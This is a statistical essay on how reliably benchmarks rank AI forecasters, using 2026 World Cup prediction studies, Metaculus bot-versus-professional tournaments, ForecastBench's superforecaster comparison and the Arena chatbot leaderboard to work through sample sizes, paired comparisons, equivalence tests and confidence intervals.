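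These percentages don't all cover the same matches. Claude's 70.7% for results and 17.2% for exact scores fit 70 and 17 out of 99 matches, while BetVictor's 68.3% and 16.3% fit 71 and 17 out of 104. If those counts are right, BetVictor got one more result right than Claude, the leader, but forecast five more matches. On the 99 matches Claude forecast, BetVictor would have got between 66 and 71 right, so Claude finished anywhere from four matches ahead to one behind. One of the Gemini systems seems to have only 85 matches. Wang, Gui and colleagues warn that the sets of matches and the timing of the forecasts differ, and they call the comparison descriptive.

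### Counting only the disagreements

Paired comparison avoids this problem by scoring two forecasters on the same matches and analyzing the difference between their scores on each match. Only matches that one forecaster gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better, just as only decisive games separated Deep Blue and Kasparov in their match.

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four models forecast all 104 matches in a project called WC2026-Agents. About 24 hours before each match, every model searched the web, gave a probability for each of the three possible results and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. ChatGPT and Grok each picked 71 results correctly, Claude 69 and Gemini 68. Picking the market's favorite every time would also have given 71 correct results.

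All four models made the same pick in 96 matches, and in each of the other eight, one model disagreed with the other three. Gemini was the odd one out in six of those, and Claude must have been in the other two, since ChatGPT and Grok agreed on every match. ChatGPT's two-match lead over Claude therefore comes from two disagreements, and ChatGPT was right in both. If the two models were equally good, ChatGPT would have a 25% chance of doing that. Its three-match lead over Gemini comes from six disagreements, in some of which both were wrong. In the matches where only one of them was right, ChatGPT led either 3–0 or 4–1, and a 4–1 score between equals has the same 19% probability as in the BKG and AlphaGo contests.

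How many matches would settle it? If the better of two models is right in 60% of decisive disagreements, the earlier formula gives about 194 disagreements for 80% power. Any two of these models disagreed on at most 8% of matches, so this takes at least

194/0.08 = 2,425 matches

That is 23 World Cups, or about 90 years. It would take even longer if a pair disagreed less often, or if both were wrong in some of their disagreements.

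If the two models disagree on 8% of matches and the better one wins 60% of those disagreements, its accuracy is only 1.6 percentage points higher (0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 8). Detecting that difference is harder if the models are tested on separate sets of matches instead of the same set, and would take about 13,500 matches for each model.

### What probabilities add

If ChatGPT and Grok keep making the same picks, they will always tie on the number correct, but scoring their probabilities can still separate them because those differ even when the picks match. The World Cup studies use Brier's original score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecast that gives each of the three possible results a one-third chance scores 0.667.

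Suppose one forecaster gives the favorite 50%, the draw 25% and the underdog 25%, and another gives the same outcomes 70%, 20% and 10%. Both pick the favorite. If it wins, they score 0.375 and 0.14, so the bolder forecaster does better. If the match is drawn, they score 0.875 and 1.14, so the more cautious one does better. Every match now provides some evidence about who is more accurate.

Telling forecasters apart may still take many matches. For example, two forecasters might always pick the same favorites, but one gives them a 60% chance and the other gives the correct 70%. Under the simpler score for win or no win, the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other when the favorite wins and loses 0.13 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per match, with a standard deviation of 0.092. Detecting that gain with 80% power takes (2.8 × 0.092/0.01)² ≈ 660 matches,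 or more than six World Cups.

The market had the best Brier score in WC2026-Agents, at 0.4688, followed by Claude at 0.4705 and Grok at 0.4706. Ding and colleagues conclude that no model beat the market, which is true on this score, though the margin is only 0.0017. Grok and Claude were both slightly ahead of the market on log loss, which scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

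Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SoccerArena*, show how much pairing forecasts by match can improve precision. They ran seven models with and without web search, with two kinds of prompt and at three times before each match. This produced 8,736 forecasts but covered only 104 matches, so they reduced every comparison to one difference per match. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.497 in the runs closest to kickoff, compared with 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds. Each score has a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.58, but the interval for the difference between them is only −0.006 to 0.008.

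If Gemini and the odds had been tested on separate matches, the interval for the difference would have been about 16 times as wide, and matching the paired test's precision would have taken about 250 times as many matches. Pairing helped this much because Gemini's probabilities were close to the market's. The result is good evidence that Gemini and the market were about equally accurate on these matches, but if Gemini is better by 0.001, showing that would take about 10,000 matches.

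None of the 21 comparisons between pairs of models was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without a correction, about one in 21 tests at the 5% level would come out significant by chance. The closest was GPT-5.5 against Mistral, with a corrected p-value of 0.055. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, so averaging all seven barely helped. Web search detectably improved the average Brier score, by 0.023, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.040.

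### The same models in a different order

Several models took part in more than one of these projects, which in effect repeated the test on the same matches, and their rankings changed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score of the seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena*, the worst of four in WC2026-Agents, and the fewest match points of six in *WORLDCUP ARENA*. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked sixth, first and first in the same three projects. The upsets were the same for every model, so luck in the matches can't explain the reversals on its own. The prompts, search tools and scoring differed between projects, and a model may also give a different answer when asked again.

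Even the market's Brier score differed between studies, at 0.469 in WC2026-Agents and 0.498 in *LLM-SoccerArena*. Its favorite was right 71 times in the first and 66 times in the second. Ding and colleagues used opening odds, mostly from one bookmaker, while Schröder and colleagues combined the closing odds of 15 to 25. The records of the results may differ too, since Schröder and colleagues give a draw rate of 27.9%, or 29 matches, while Wang, Bian and colleagues count 27 draws. Because the studies differ, Claude's 0.4705 in WC2026-Agents is not evidence that it beat the closing odds, which scored 0.498 in *LLM-SoccerArena*.

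Rankings also depend on how the organizers add up the points. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, each model made seven predictions per match, including the exact score and whether both teams would score. Claude won with 897 points and GLM came last with 813. To test how firm this order was, the organizers drew 104 matches at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the points. They did this 10,000 times, and Claude finished first on match points in 54% of the draws. Its lead over GPT was 22 points, with an interval from −49 to +94.

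They then scored the same predictions in five ways. Claude led in three of them, Seed led in the second half of the tournament, and GPT led when every day counted equally. Claude came fifth on that measure because much of its lead came from a few good days.

In the ten-assistant study, the knockout stage largely determined the final totals. GPT-5.5 Thinking won with 744 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 717. Points for group matches ranged only from 246 to 270, while points for the knockout stage ranged from 0 to 242 and had a correlation of 0.986 with the final total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the most group results right but finished sixth, and Perplexity Pro led after the group stage but finished ninth. One early mistake in a knockout bracket can ruin several later predictions, so the knockout points are far from independent trials. GPT-5.5 Thinking was also the only assistant to name Spain as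 champion, which earned it 20 points, most of its lead, and Spain needed extra time to win the final.

A scale can also make small differences look larger. Wang, Gui and colleagues report "a clearer gain" for their best system on a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct scores, with 68.5 against 53.4 for BetVictor. These figures are raw averages passed through an S-shaped curve. Reversing the curve gives 73.8 against 70.6, so the 15-point lead becomes about 3 points out of 100.

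Naming the champion is weaker evidence than any of these tables because it is a single event. IT之家's *西班牙时隔16年再捧大力神杯，EA连续5届成功预测世界杯冠军* (2026) reports that the video game company EA has named five World Cup winners in a row by simulating the tournament. If each pick had a 15% chance of being right, the chance of getting all five right was about 1 in 13,000. But many people and companies predict champions, so for anyone who noticed EA after its fourth success, only the 2026 pick was a fresh test. Getting that pick right is 2-to-1 evidence that EA is right 30% of the time rather than 15%.

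### Why profit is a poor measure of accuracy

The models in WC2026-Agents also bet on the matches, and their profits bore little relation to their accuracy:

| Model | Brier score | Bets | Total staked | Profit | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0.4705 | 73 | $1,519 | −$275 | −18% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | 104 | $6,305 | +$650 | +10% |
| ChatGPT | 0.4729 | 55 | $1,471 | +$118 | +8% |
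| Gemini | 0.4828 | 103 | $8,660 | +$322 | +4% |

Claude had the best Brier score of the four but was the only one to lose money. It often bet on draws and underdogs, and it tended to bet more when it was less confident. These betting choices are separate from the quality of its probabilities, and they make its return noisier. Claude won 33% of its bets at average odds that would return about $2.50 for each dollar staked. Even with equal stakes, the standard error of its return would be about 14 percentage points, so a loss of 18% is only 1.3 standard errors below zero.

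Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models made. But that result is also uncertain. With 71 wins at average odds of 1.61, the standard deviation is about $75 for one bet and $765 for all 104, so the profit is 1.4 standard errors above zero. Favorites won more often at this World Cup than their odds implied, and the same rule could easily lose money at the next one.

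Ding and colleagues say that betting against the market lost money for every model, but in their own table Grok's bets against the favorite returned 33%. Grok made only five such bets, which is too few to prove anything either way.

A bad forecaster can make money from betting. Suppose a team has a 60% chance of winning, a bookmaker offers even money, which implies 50%, and a model estimates 90%. The model's error is three times the bookmaker's, but betting on the team still gains 20 cents per dollar on average. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) develops this idea and tests it on sports betting. Even a perfectly accurate forecaster loses the bookmaker's margin on average if the bookmaker's probabilities are accurate too.

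*Not feeling the buzz* (2023) warns that a forecasting model can show a profit just by taking odds well above the bookmakers' average. A bettor can find such odds by comparing bookmakers, without knowing anything about the teams. The paper also warns that a few outlying odds, which may be data errors, can change the returns a lot.

### How many bets reveal a skilled forecaster

*Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) describes a strategy of betting with bookmakers whose odds were well above the average. Over five months, 265 bets with real money made a profit of $957.50, a return of 8.5%.

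The bets won 47.2% of the time, so the average odds were about 1.085/0.472 = 2.3, and the profit on a $1 bet had a standard deviation of about $1.15. The standard error of the return was 1.15/√265 = 7 points. The 8.5% return on the 265 real bets was therefore only 1.2 standard errors above zero, and confirming a return of that size would take about 1,400 bets. Adding the strategy's simulated bets brings the total to 672, with a return of 6.2%, or 1.4 standard errors above zero. A test on historical odds provides stronger evidence, with a return 10.8 standard deviations above the average for random betting. The bookmakers soon limited the stakes they would accept. These limits suggest they took the strategy seriously, but also made it harder to build a long record.

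The number of bets needed depends heavily on the odds. At a fair price, a $1 bet that pays d dollars including the stake has a standard deviation of √(d − 1). For 80% power, the number of bets is about

N = (2.8/edge)² × (d − 1)

where the edge is the average profit per dollar.

| Chance implied by the price | Bets to detect a 5% edge | Bets to detect a 10% edge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 67% | 1,570 | 390 |
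| 50% | 3,140 | 780 |
| 20% | 12,500 | 3,140 |
| 8% | 36,100 | 9,000 |

A bettor with a 5% edge at even money who bet on every match would need about 30 World Cups to prove it. Bettors who back long shots need the most bets to prove an edge, though their wins are the most impressive. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) makes a similar point about prices. If 100 people each pay 8 cents for a token that pays a dollar when an event happens, and eight of them get paid, the price was right on average and none of the eight has shown that it was wrong.

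Forecast scores also vary with the luck of the season. *Investigating the efficiency of the Asian handicap football betting market* (2020) reports how one forecasting model scored in 13 seasons of England's Premier League. Its scores, measured with a version of the Brier score that also counts how far off a forecast was, ranged from 0.184 to 0.213 (lower is better). The worst was in 2015–16, when Leicester City unexpectedly won the league. By the same kind of score, the seven models in *LLM-SoccerArena* ranged only from 0.150 to 0.163. The one model's scores varied between seasons by more than twice the gap between the best and worst of those seven, even though a season has 380 matches, more than three times as many as a World Cup.

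## When a forecasting tournament finds no clear winner

Bookmakers publish odds for every World Cup match, which gives football forecasters a standard to beat. Few questions about politics, business or science have odds that good, so AI systems that forecast them usually compete with skilled people. The forecasting website Metaculus has compared people with AI systems six times since 2024, each time with a team of ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") against a team of the ten best bots. The bots are programs, usually built on language models with search tools, that research each question and submit a forecast automatically. The Pros scored higher all six times, but the last two margins were tiny.

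### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament that ran from January to April 2026. In it, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered a random 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the other 198 and put the top ten in the bot team. Because the ranking used separate questions, lucky forecasts that helped a bot make the team did not count in the comparison with the Pros.

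On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of those three days, without seeing the Pros' forecasts, so they had less time but slightly more recent news.

The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. If the answer turns out to be yes, it is

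score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability of yes / Pro team's probability of yes)

If the answer is no, the score uses the probabilities of "no" instead. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 50%. The bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.5) = +18.2 if the event happens and 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) = −22.3 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 50%, the bots' error lowers their score by an average of 2 points per question, but luck moves each score by about 20 points in either direction.

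| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 5.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 5.4 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 4.3 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 1.8 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | about 3.2 |

In Q2 2025, the bots scored −20.03 on 93 shared questions, which means they typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did (e^(−0.2003) = 0.82). In spring 2026, on 99 shared questions, they typically gave it about 1% less.

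The summer interval is an estimate based on the p-value. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, by Metaculus's Ben Wilson (2026), gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which means the 0.26-point gap is 0.082 standard errors. One standard error is therefore about 3.2 points (0.26/0.082). This standard error implies a p-value of 0.79 for the change since spring, close to the published 0.784.

### How much the spring tournament could detect

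The spring interval is 7.24 points wide. Dividing half of that by 1.98 (slightly more than 1.96, because the sample is small) gives a standard error of 1.83. The standard deviation of the score on a single question is then

1.83 × √99 = 18.2 points

Suppose the Pros really are better by 1.25 points per question. For an 80% chance of confirming this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the tournament would need

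((1.96 + 0.84) × 18.2/1.25)² ≈ 1,650 questions

With 99 questions, a tournament had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a gap of 1.25 points. At three tournaments a year, it would take more than five years to collect enough questions to detect the smaller gap reliably, and the bots would have changed many times by then.

Spring's published p-value of 0.247 is one-sided. The two-sided figure is 0.49, compared with 0.935 for summer.

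The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, which fits 63 out of 99. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would happen about 1% of the time. The Pros won clearly by this count, but the bots' wins tended to be larger, so the two teams were nearly level on average.

The average score is a better measure than the share of questions won. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 75% will beat one who says 70% in 70% of cases, but will score 0.6 points lower per question on average, because the occasional loss is much larger than the usual gain. A team can therefore win most of the questions by being slightly overconfident. The Pros' 64% win rate shows that the two teams forecast differently, but it is weak evidence that the Pros forecast better.

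Individual Pros did better against individual bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. Metaculus bases that ranking on total points, so a bot that skips questions falls behind. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered 71 of the 99 questions and had a higher average score than six of the Pros, but the interval around its average was very wide. In summer, four Pros finished above every bot.

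Bots scored better in teams. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros may have gained less from pooling their forecasts because they had already read each other's. But adding weaker bots lowers a team's score. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie applies to a small group of top bots and is weak evidence about the typical bot.

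### When "no difference" means equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the test is too small. With only ten questions, a test would probably have missed even the 20-point gap of Q2 2025. Someone who wanted to report that AI was "statistically indistinguishable" from experts could therefore make that result more likely by asking fewer questions.

Metaculus warns that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie", but the result is still some evidence about whether the teams were equal. The score of −1.25 is 6.5 times as likely if the teams were equal as if the bots were 5 points worse. But it is 1.3 times as likely if the bots were 1.25 points worse as if the teams were equal. These likelihood ratios make the tournament moderately good evidence against a large gap, but almost no evidence about whether there was a small one.

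An equivalence test turns this around and asks whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Somebody first decides how large a gap would matter, say m points. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a bot score as low as −m and one as high as +m, each at the 5% level. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. (The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at its own end.) For spring 2026 it is

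−1.25 ± 1.66 × 1.83 = −4.3 to +1.8

Based on this result, the teams therefore count as equivalent only if the margin is at least 4.3 points, so they would pass with a margin of 5 but not 3.

Whether 4.3 points is small is a matter of judgment. A forecaster would lose that much on average by saying 36% or 64% whenever the true chance was 50%. It is also more than the gap between the first and eighth Pros in the spring table, who averaged 25.3 and 22.1. Most people who hear that bots have "matched" professionals probably imagine a smaller gap.

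The summer score was closer to zero but is weaker evidence of equality. Its 90% interval runs from about −5.6 to +5.0, so it supports equality only to within 5.6 points.

Choosing the margin after seeing the interval would defeat the purpose, since some margin always works. Metaculus could announce one before the next tournament and choose the number of questions to suit it. If the teams are truly equal and scores vary as they did in spring, an 80% chance of showing equivalence takes

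((1.645 + 1.28) × 18.2/m)² questions

For a margin of 2 points that is about 700 questions, or seven tournaments. A margin of 1 point would take about 2,800.

### Fourth place, third place and a lead in August

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup of about 50 questions that is open to both people and bots. A bot from the company Mantic finished fourth in the autumn 2025 Cup, the best result for an AI up to then. It finished ahead of 99% of the human competitors, according to news coverage. In spring 2026, a bot from another company, Preseen, came third behind two people.

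The 99% figure includes everyone who submitted a forecast. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 23rd out of 539 in the same autumn Cup, and also 23rd among the 42 who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions. All 22 forecasters ahead of it were therefore in that smaller group. So Mantic came fourth among about 42 regular participants, and an average member of that group would finish fourth or better about 10% of the time.

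In spring 2026 there were 54 regular participants. An average participant would finish in the top three 6% of the time, but several companies entered bots. With five average bots among the 54, at least one would make the top three 26% of the time.

On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes was leading the summer Cup with 661 points. The best person, benshindel, had 621. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places. If these two forecasters' scores differed from question to question by as much as the Pro and bot teams' scores did in spring, the standard deviation of the gap over 50 questions is about

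18.2 × √50 = 129 points

The 40-point lead was less than a third of that. Two individuals probably differ more than two teams do, which would make the lead even less conclusive. The table is better evidence about bots as a group, since one lucky run can't easily explain five bots in the top ten. But like the football models, bots tend to make similar forecasts, so a few surprising outcomes could have lifted all five.

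The blogger Scott Alexander looked at the spring Cup and the first weeks of the summer one in July. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he argues that forecasting contests involve a lot of luck, so people and AI were in a "statistical dead heat". Two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the summer top ten at that point. If only luck separated 54 regular participants, we would expect about two of the ten to repeat, and four or more would do so 7% of the time. This is mild evidence that the leaders differ in skill, but it shows little about whether the people or the bots are more skilled.

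The finishing order in a contest of 50 questions couldn't show who was better, so "dead heat", which means that the competitors finished level, is too strong. In his more careful full assessment, Alexander thought the best people and bots were too close to tell apart, and guessed that bots were slightly better in finance and people slightly better at everything else. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

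By November the claim was stronger. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, citing the Cup and the ForecastBench benchmark. That may well be true, but neither a high finish in the Cup nor a nonsignificant difference is enough to establish it.

De Neufville is more cautious about the Cups and calls them "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He works with Preseen, which gives him a reason to emphasize the bots' success, so his caution is more credible. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but a year later he thought they were close.

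### Parity with people last surveyed in 2024

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from them. It gave these one-sided p-values for the hypothesis that a system was as accurate as the superforecasters:

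| System | p-value | Gap in standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cassi AI | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| xAI, first entry | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| xAI, second entry | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 | 1.1 |

The conversion in the third column assumes a normal distribution. The superforecasters still led the overall table, so these gaps are in their favor.

None of these p-values would normally count as evidence of a difference, but the evidence is stronger for some of the four systems than for others. For Google DeepMind, a gap of the observed size makes the result e^(1.1²/2) = 1.8 times as likely as equality does. For Cassi, that ratio is close to 1. Even Cassi's p-value of 0.41 does not establish how large a gap there could be. The institute says that the intervals overlap a lot and fit parity better than an AI lead.

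A program generates the benchmark's "dataset" questions from series such as share prices and economic statistics, while its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions, and Cassi had become the first to rank above them on market questions. Cassi's score probably includes some good luck, because it was the best of many entries.

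A bigger problem is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems of 2026 answered later questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable with time. Putting AlphaGo and Lee Sedol on one rating scale posed a similar problem. The confidence intervals may not account for errors in the institute's estimates, and asking more new questions won't remove those errors.

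*The Copier Line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark, finds that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the scale's reference point changed. Their adjusted score hadn't changed since July 2024. Somebody comparing an AI system's new index with the superforecasters' old one could therefore mistake the change in scale for progress, or for a lack of it.

### Good Judgment's objections

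The strongest public reply came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and would lose business if AI could forecast equally well. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the 2024 baseline consists of people who worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and randomized trials found that teams outperform individuals. The company also says that many "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

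Good Judgment's objections should be judged separately from its stake in the answer. The Metaculus comparison addresses two of them. The Pros were a current team who answered the same questions at the same time as the bots, and they could discuss them. Good Judgment cited the Metaculus results in its favor, saying that the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was a fair description of most of the results up to Q2 2025, but the margin had almost disappeared in the two 2026 results, which came out later. The complaint about the choice of questions still stands, because Metaculus also asks mostly about the next few months.

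Good Judgment's own evidence is weak. The company says that AI hasn't equaled superforecasters in its client work, but adds that the sample is small. It also points to the US Federal Reserve's interest rate cut in September 2025, which superforecasters had given a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the outcome favors the superforecasters' probability over the market's by only 1/0.92 = 1.09 to 1. Ten such successes in a row would favor it by 2.3 to 1, and a single failure would refute a forecast of 100%.

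Good Judgment's last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each market question. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. A system that repeats the price will be about as accurate as the market, which may be enough to match superforecasters even if the system has no forecasting ability of its own.

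A better test is whether entrants beat the market price. *The Copier Line* finds that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. An entrant who copied the price would have beaten 84% of the field. Some forecasters may still be slightly better than the market, since a small improvement is as hard to prove here as it is against football's closing odds.

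People who copied the market price would also match the best systems on these questions, so a tie on market questions is weak evidence of judgment in either group. Hiding the price from some entrants would help, as would scoring each forecast by how much it improved on the price.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that the baseline from another single round would also go out of date as AI systems keep changing. That is true, but a new round would still allow a comparison of current systems and superforecasters on the same questions, which the 2024 data can't provide. The result will be more conclusive if the round has enough questions to detect a margin chosen beforehand, and if the superforecasters can work as they normally do.

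### Can several seasons be added together?

If one season of about 100 questions is too small, adding up several seems the obvious solution. The usual method gives each season a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, so that precise seasons count more. For the two seasons of 2026, the weights are 1/1.83² = 0.30 and 1/3.2² = 0.10:

(0.30 × (−1.25) + 0.10 × (−0.26))/0.40 = −1.0

The standard error of this average is 1/√0.40 = 1.6, which gives a 90% interval of about −3.6 to +1.6. The smallest supported margin therefore falls from 4.3 points to 3.6. Adding a second tournament improved the result only modestly, mostly because the summer scores were noisy.

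Pooling all six seasons gives an average of −5.0, with a standard error of 1.3 and a 95% interval from −7.7 to −2.4. The Pros are now significantly ahead, with a p-value of about 0.0002. But the pooled average is too high for the bots of the first four seasons, which averaged −14.9, and too low for those of the last two, which averaged −1.0. A gap that large would almost never arise if the bots' level relative to the Pros had stayed the same.

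Counting wins has the same flaw. The Pros won all six seasons, which would happen once in 64 times if the teams had been equal throughout. But hardly anybody thinks they were equal in 2024. For the bots of 2026, the relevant record is the Pros' two wins out of two, which would happen a quarter of the time if the teams were equal.

Pooling makes more sense within the first four seasons. After the fourth, Metaculus said that it could see no trend, and that the bots' true score might have been about −15 all along. The results are consistent with this, since differences at least as large as those between the four seasons would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the true score were constant. Even if the gap between the bots and the Pros was constant, both may have been improving. Metaculus entered nearly the same simple GPT-4o bot each time, and it fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96. This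 suggests that the other bots were improving, although late entrants and changes to its search tool make the ranks hard to compare. The Pros had also had time to practice as a team.

The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be luck. The change of 18.8 points has a standard error of √(4.3² + 1.8²) = 4.7, so it is four standard errors above zero. A change in the mix of questions explains little of it. Bots had done worst on multiple-choice questions in 2025, and these fell from 17 of 93 to 9 of 99, but reweighting the 2025 scores to the spring mix raises them only from −20.0 to −18.7.

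A trend line allows for change between seasons, but it requires an assumption about how fast scores change. A straight line through the first four scores falls 3.5 points a quarter and would have predicted about −30 for early 2026. Alexander used a different Metaculus series, which tracks standard models over time. He extended its line to July 2026 and added nine months of progress to account for the extra research tools that specialized bots use. This put the best bots at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. At 0.9 points a month, the bots would close the gap in under six months. But the nine-month figure was about nine months old, and people in the field told him it was probably too low.

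Another way to use an old season is to give it less weight according to how much the competitors may have changed. Suppose the bots' true score relative to the Pros typically moves by 5 points between seasons. As evidence about the summer team, the spring result then has a standard error of

√(1.83² + 5²) = 5.3

This is larger than the summer result's standard error of 3.2. Combining the two lowers it only to 2.7, compared with 1.6 if nothing had changed. Under the same assumption, the four seasons from 2024 and 2025 would add almost nothing.

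Metaculus could make pooling more useful by entering some bots unchanged in several seasons alongside the new ones. Each of these bots would answer more questions, so its skill could be measured more precisely, and the gap between old and new bots on shared questions would show how much performance had changed. The old bots would gradually become less relevant, but unlike the superforecasters of 2024, they would answer the same questions as the new bots.

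## How firm the ranks on chatbot leaderboards are

The order of the top two models on the best-known chatbot leaderboard is still uncertain, even with more than nine million votes. A forecasting tournament with 100 questions is too small to tell close competitors apart.

The Arena leaderboard started in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before taking its current name. It ranks AI models by how often people prefer their answers to those of other models. No person competes, so first place doesn't mean that a model has outperformed people. The leaderboard is still useful here because it shows how a very large number of votes reduces the effect of luck, and which errors remain.

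### From a vote to a rank

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the original method in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. A Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

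Each rating comes with a 95% confidence interval. Until July 2025 the site calculated these intervals by resampling the votes at random, as *WORLDCUP ARENA* did with its matches. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a formula now gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. The site also began giving less weight to pairings that occur often, which made the intervals somewhat wider.

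The intervals determine a range of ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Arena listed these leaders shortly before Google's Gemini 4 Neon joined the table in November 2026:

| Model | Rating | Votes | Range of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
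| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |

Muse Wonder's interval reaches 1517, which touches both of Google's intervals, so Muse Wonder could rank first. Claude Opus 5.5's interval stops at 1513, below both of Google's, so the model can rank no higher than third.

This rule is conservative for any single pair. Argon leads Muse Wonder by 11 points, and the standard error of that gap is √((5/1.96)² + (6/1.96)²) = 4.0. The lead is therefore 2.8 standard errors, with a two-sided p-value of 0.006, even though the two models' intervals touch. Some caution makes sense because the more than 400 models form over 80,000 pairs.

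### How much a narrow lead means

By the Elo formula, a model with a 10-point lead should get

1/(1 + 10^(−10/400)) = 51.4%

of the votes in a direct contest. The earlier formula for the number of games then gives the votes needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lead:

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4998)/0.0144)² ≈ 9,500

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
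| 1 | 50.1% | 950,000 |
| 4 | 50.6% | 59,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | 19,300 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |

These figures leave out ties, which make up about a quarter of the votes. (In Arena's version of the table without ties, Argon has 15,792 votes instead of 20,779.) Collecting 9,500 decisive votes therefore takes about 12,500 votes in all.

Two models seldom meet on a leaderboard this long, so comparing them relies mostly on their results against other models. Each rating then has its own error, and confirming a 10-point lead takes about 19,000 votes per model. Together, that is four times as many votes as a direct contest between the two would take.

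Readers can estimate the margin of error from the number of votes. Between models of similar strength, one percentage point of the vote is worth about 7 rating points. After N votes the share has a standard error of 50/√N percentage points, so the rating has one of about 347/√N, and the 95% margin is about

680/√N

For Carbon this gives 680/√4,273 = 10.4 points and for Argon 4.7, very close to the published 10 and 5.

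On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Carbon was first with a score of 1527, followed by Argon with 1520 and Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder with 1512 each. Based on the margins of error in the earlier table, the 7-point gap between Carbon and Argon has a standard error of 5.7 and a 95% interval from −4 to +18. Carbon is probably the better of the two on this measure, but they could plausibly swap places.

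The nine million votes barely help because only a few thousand of them involve Carbon. Confirming a 7-point lead would take about 39,000 votes for each model. Argon joined the leaderboard on September 30 and had about 21,000 votes within seven weeks. At that rate it would reach 39,000 about three months after joining, and by then newer models will probably have overtaken both.

Rankings within a single category of question are even less certain. On software and IT questions, Carbon led by only one point on the same day, according to Arena (2026). In a small category listed in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leader had only 377 votes and a margin of error of ±33 points, so its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd.

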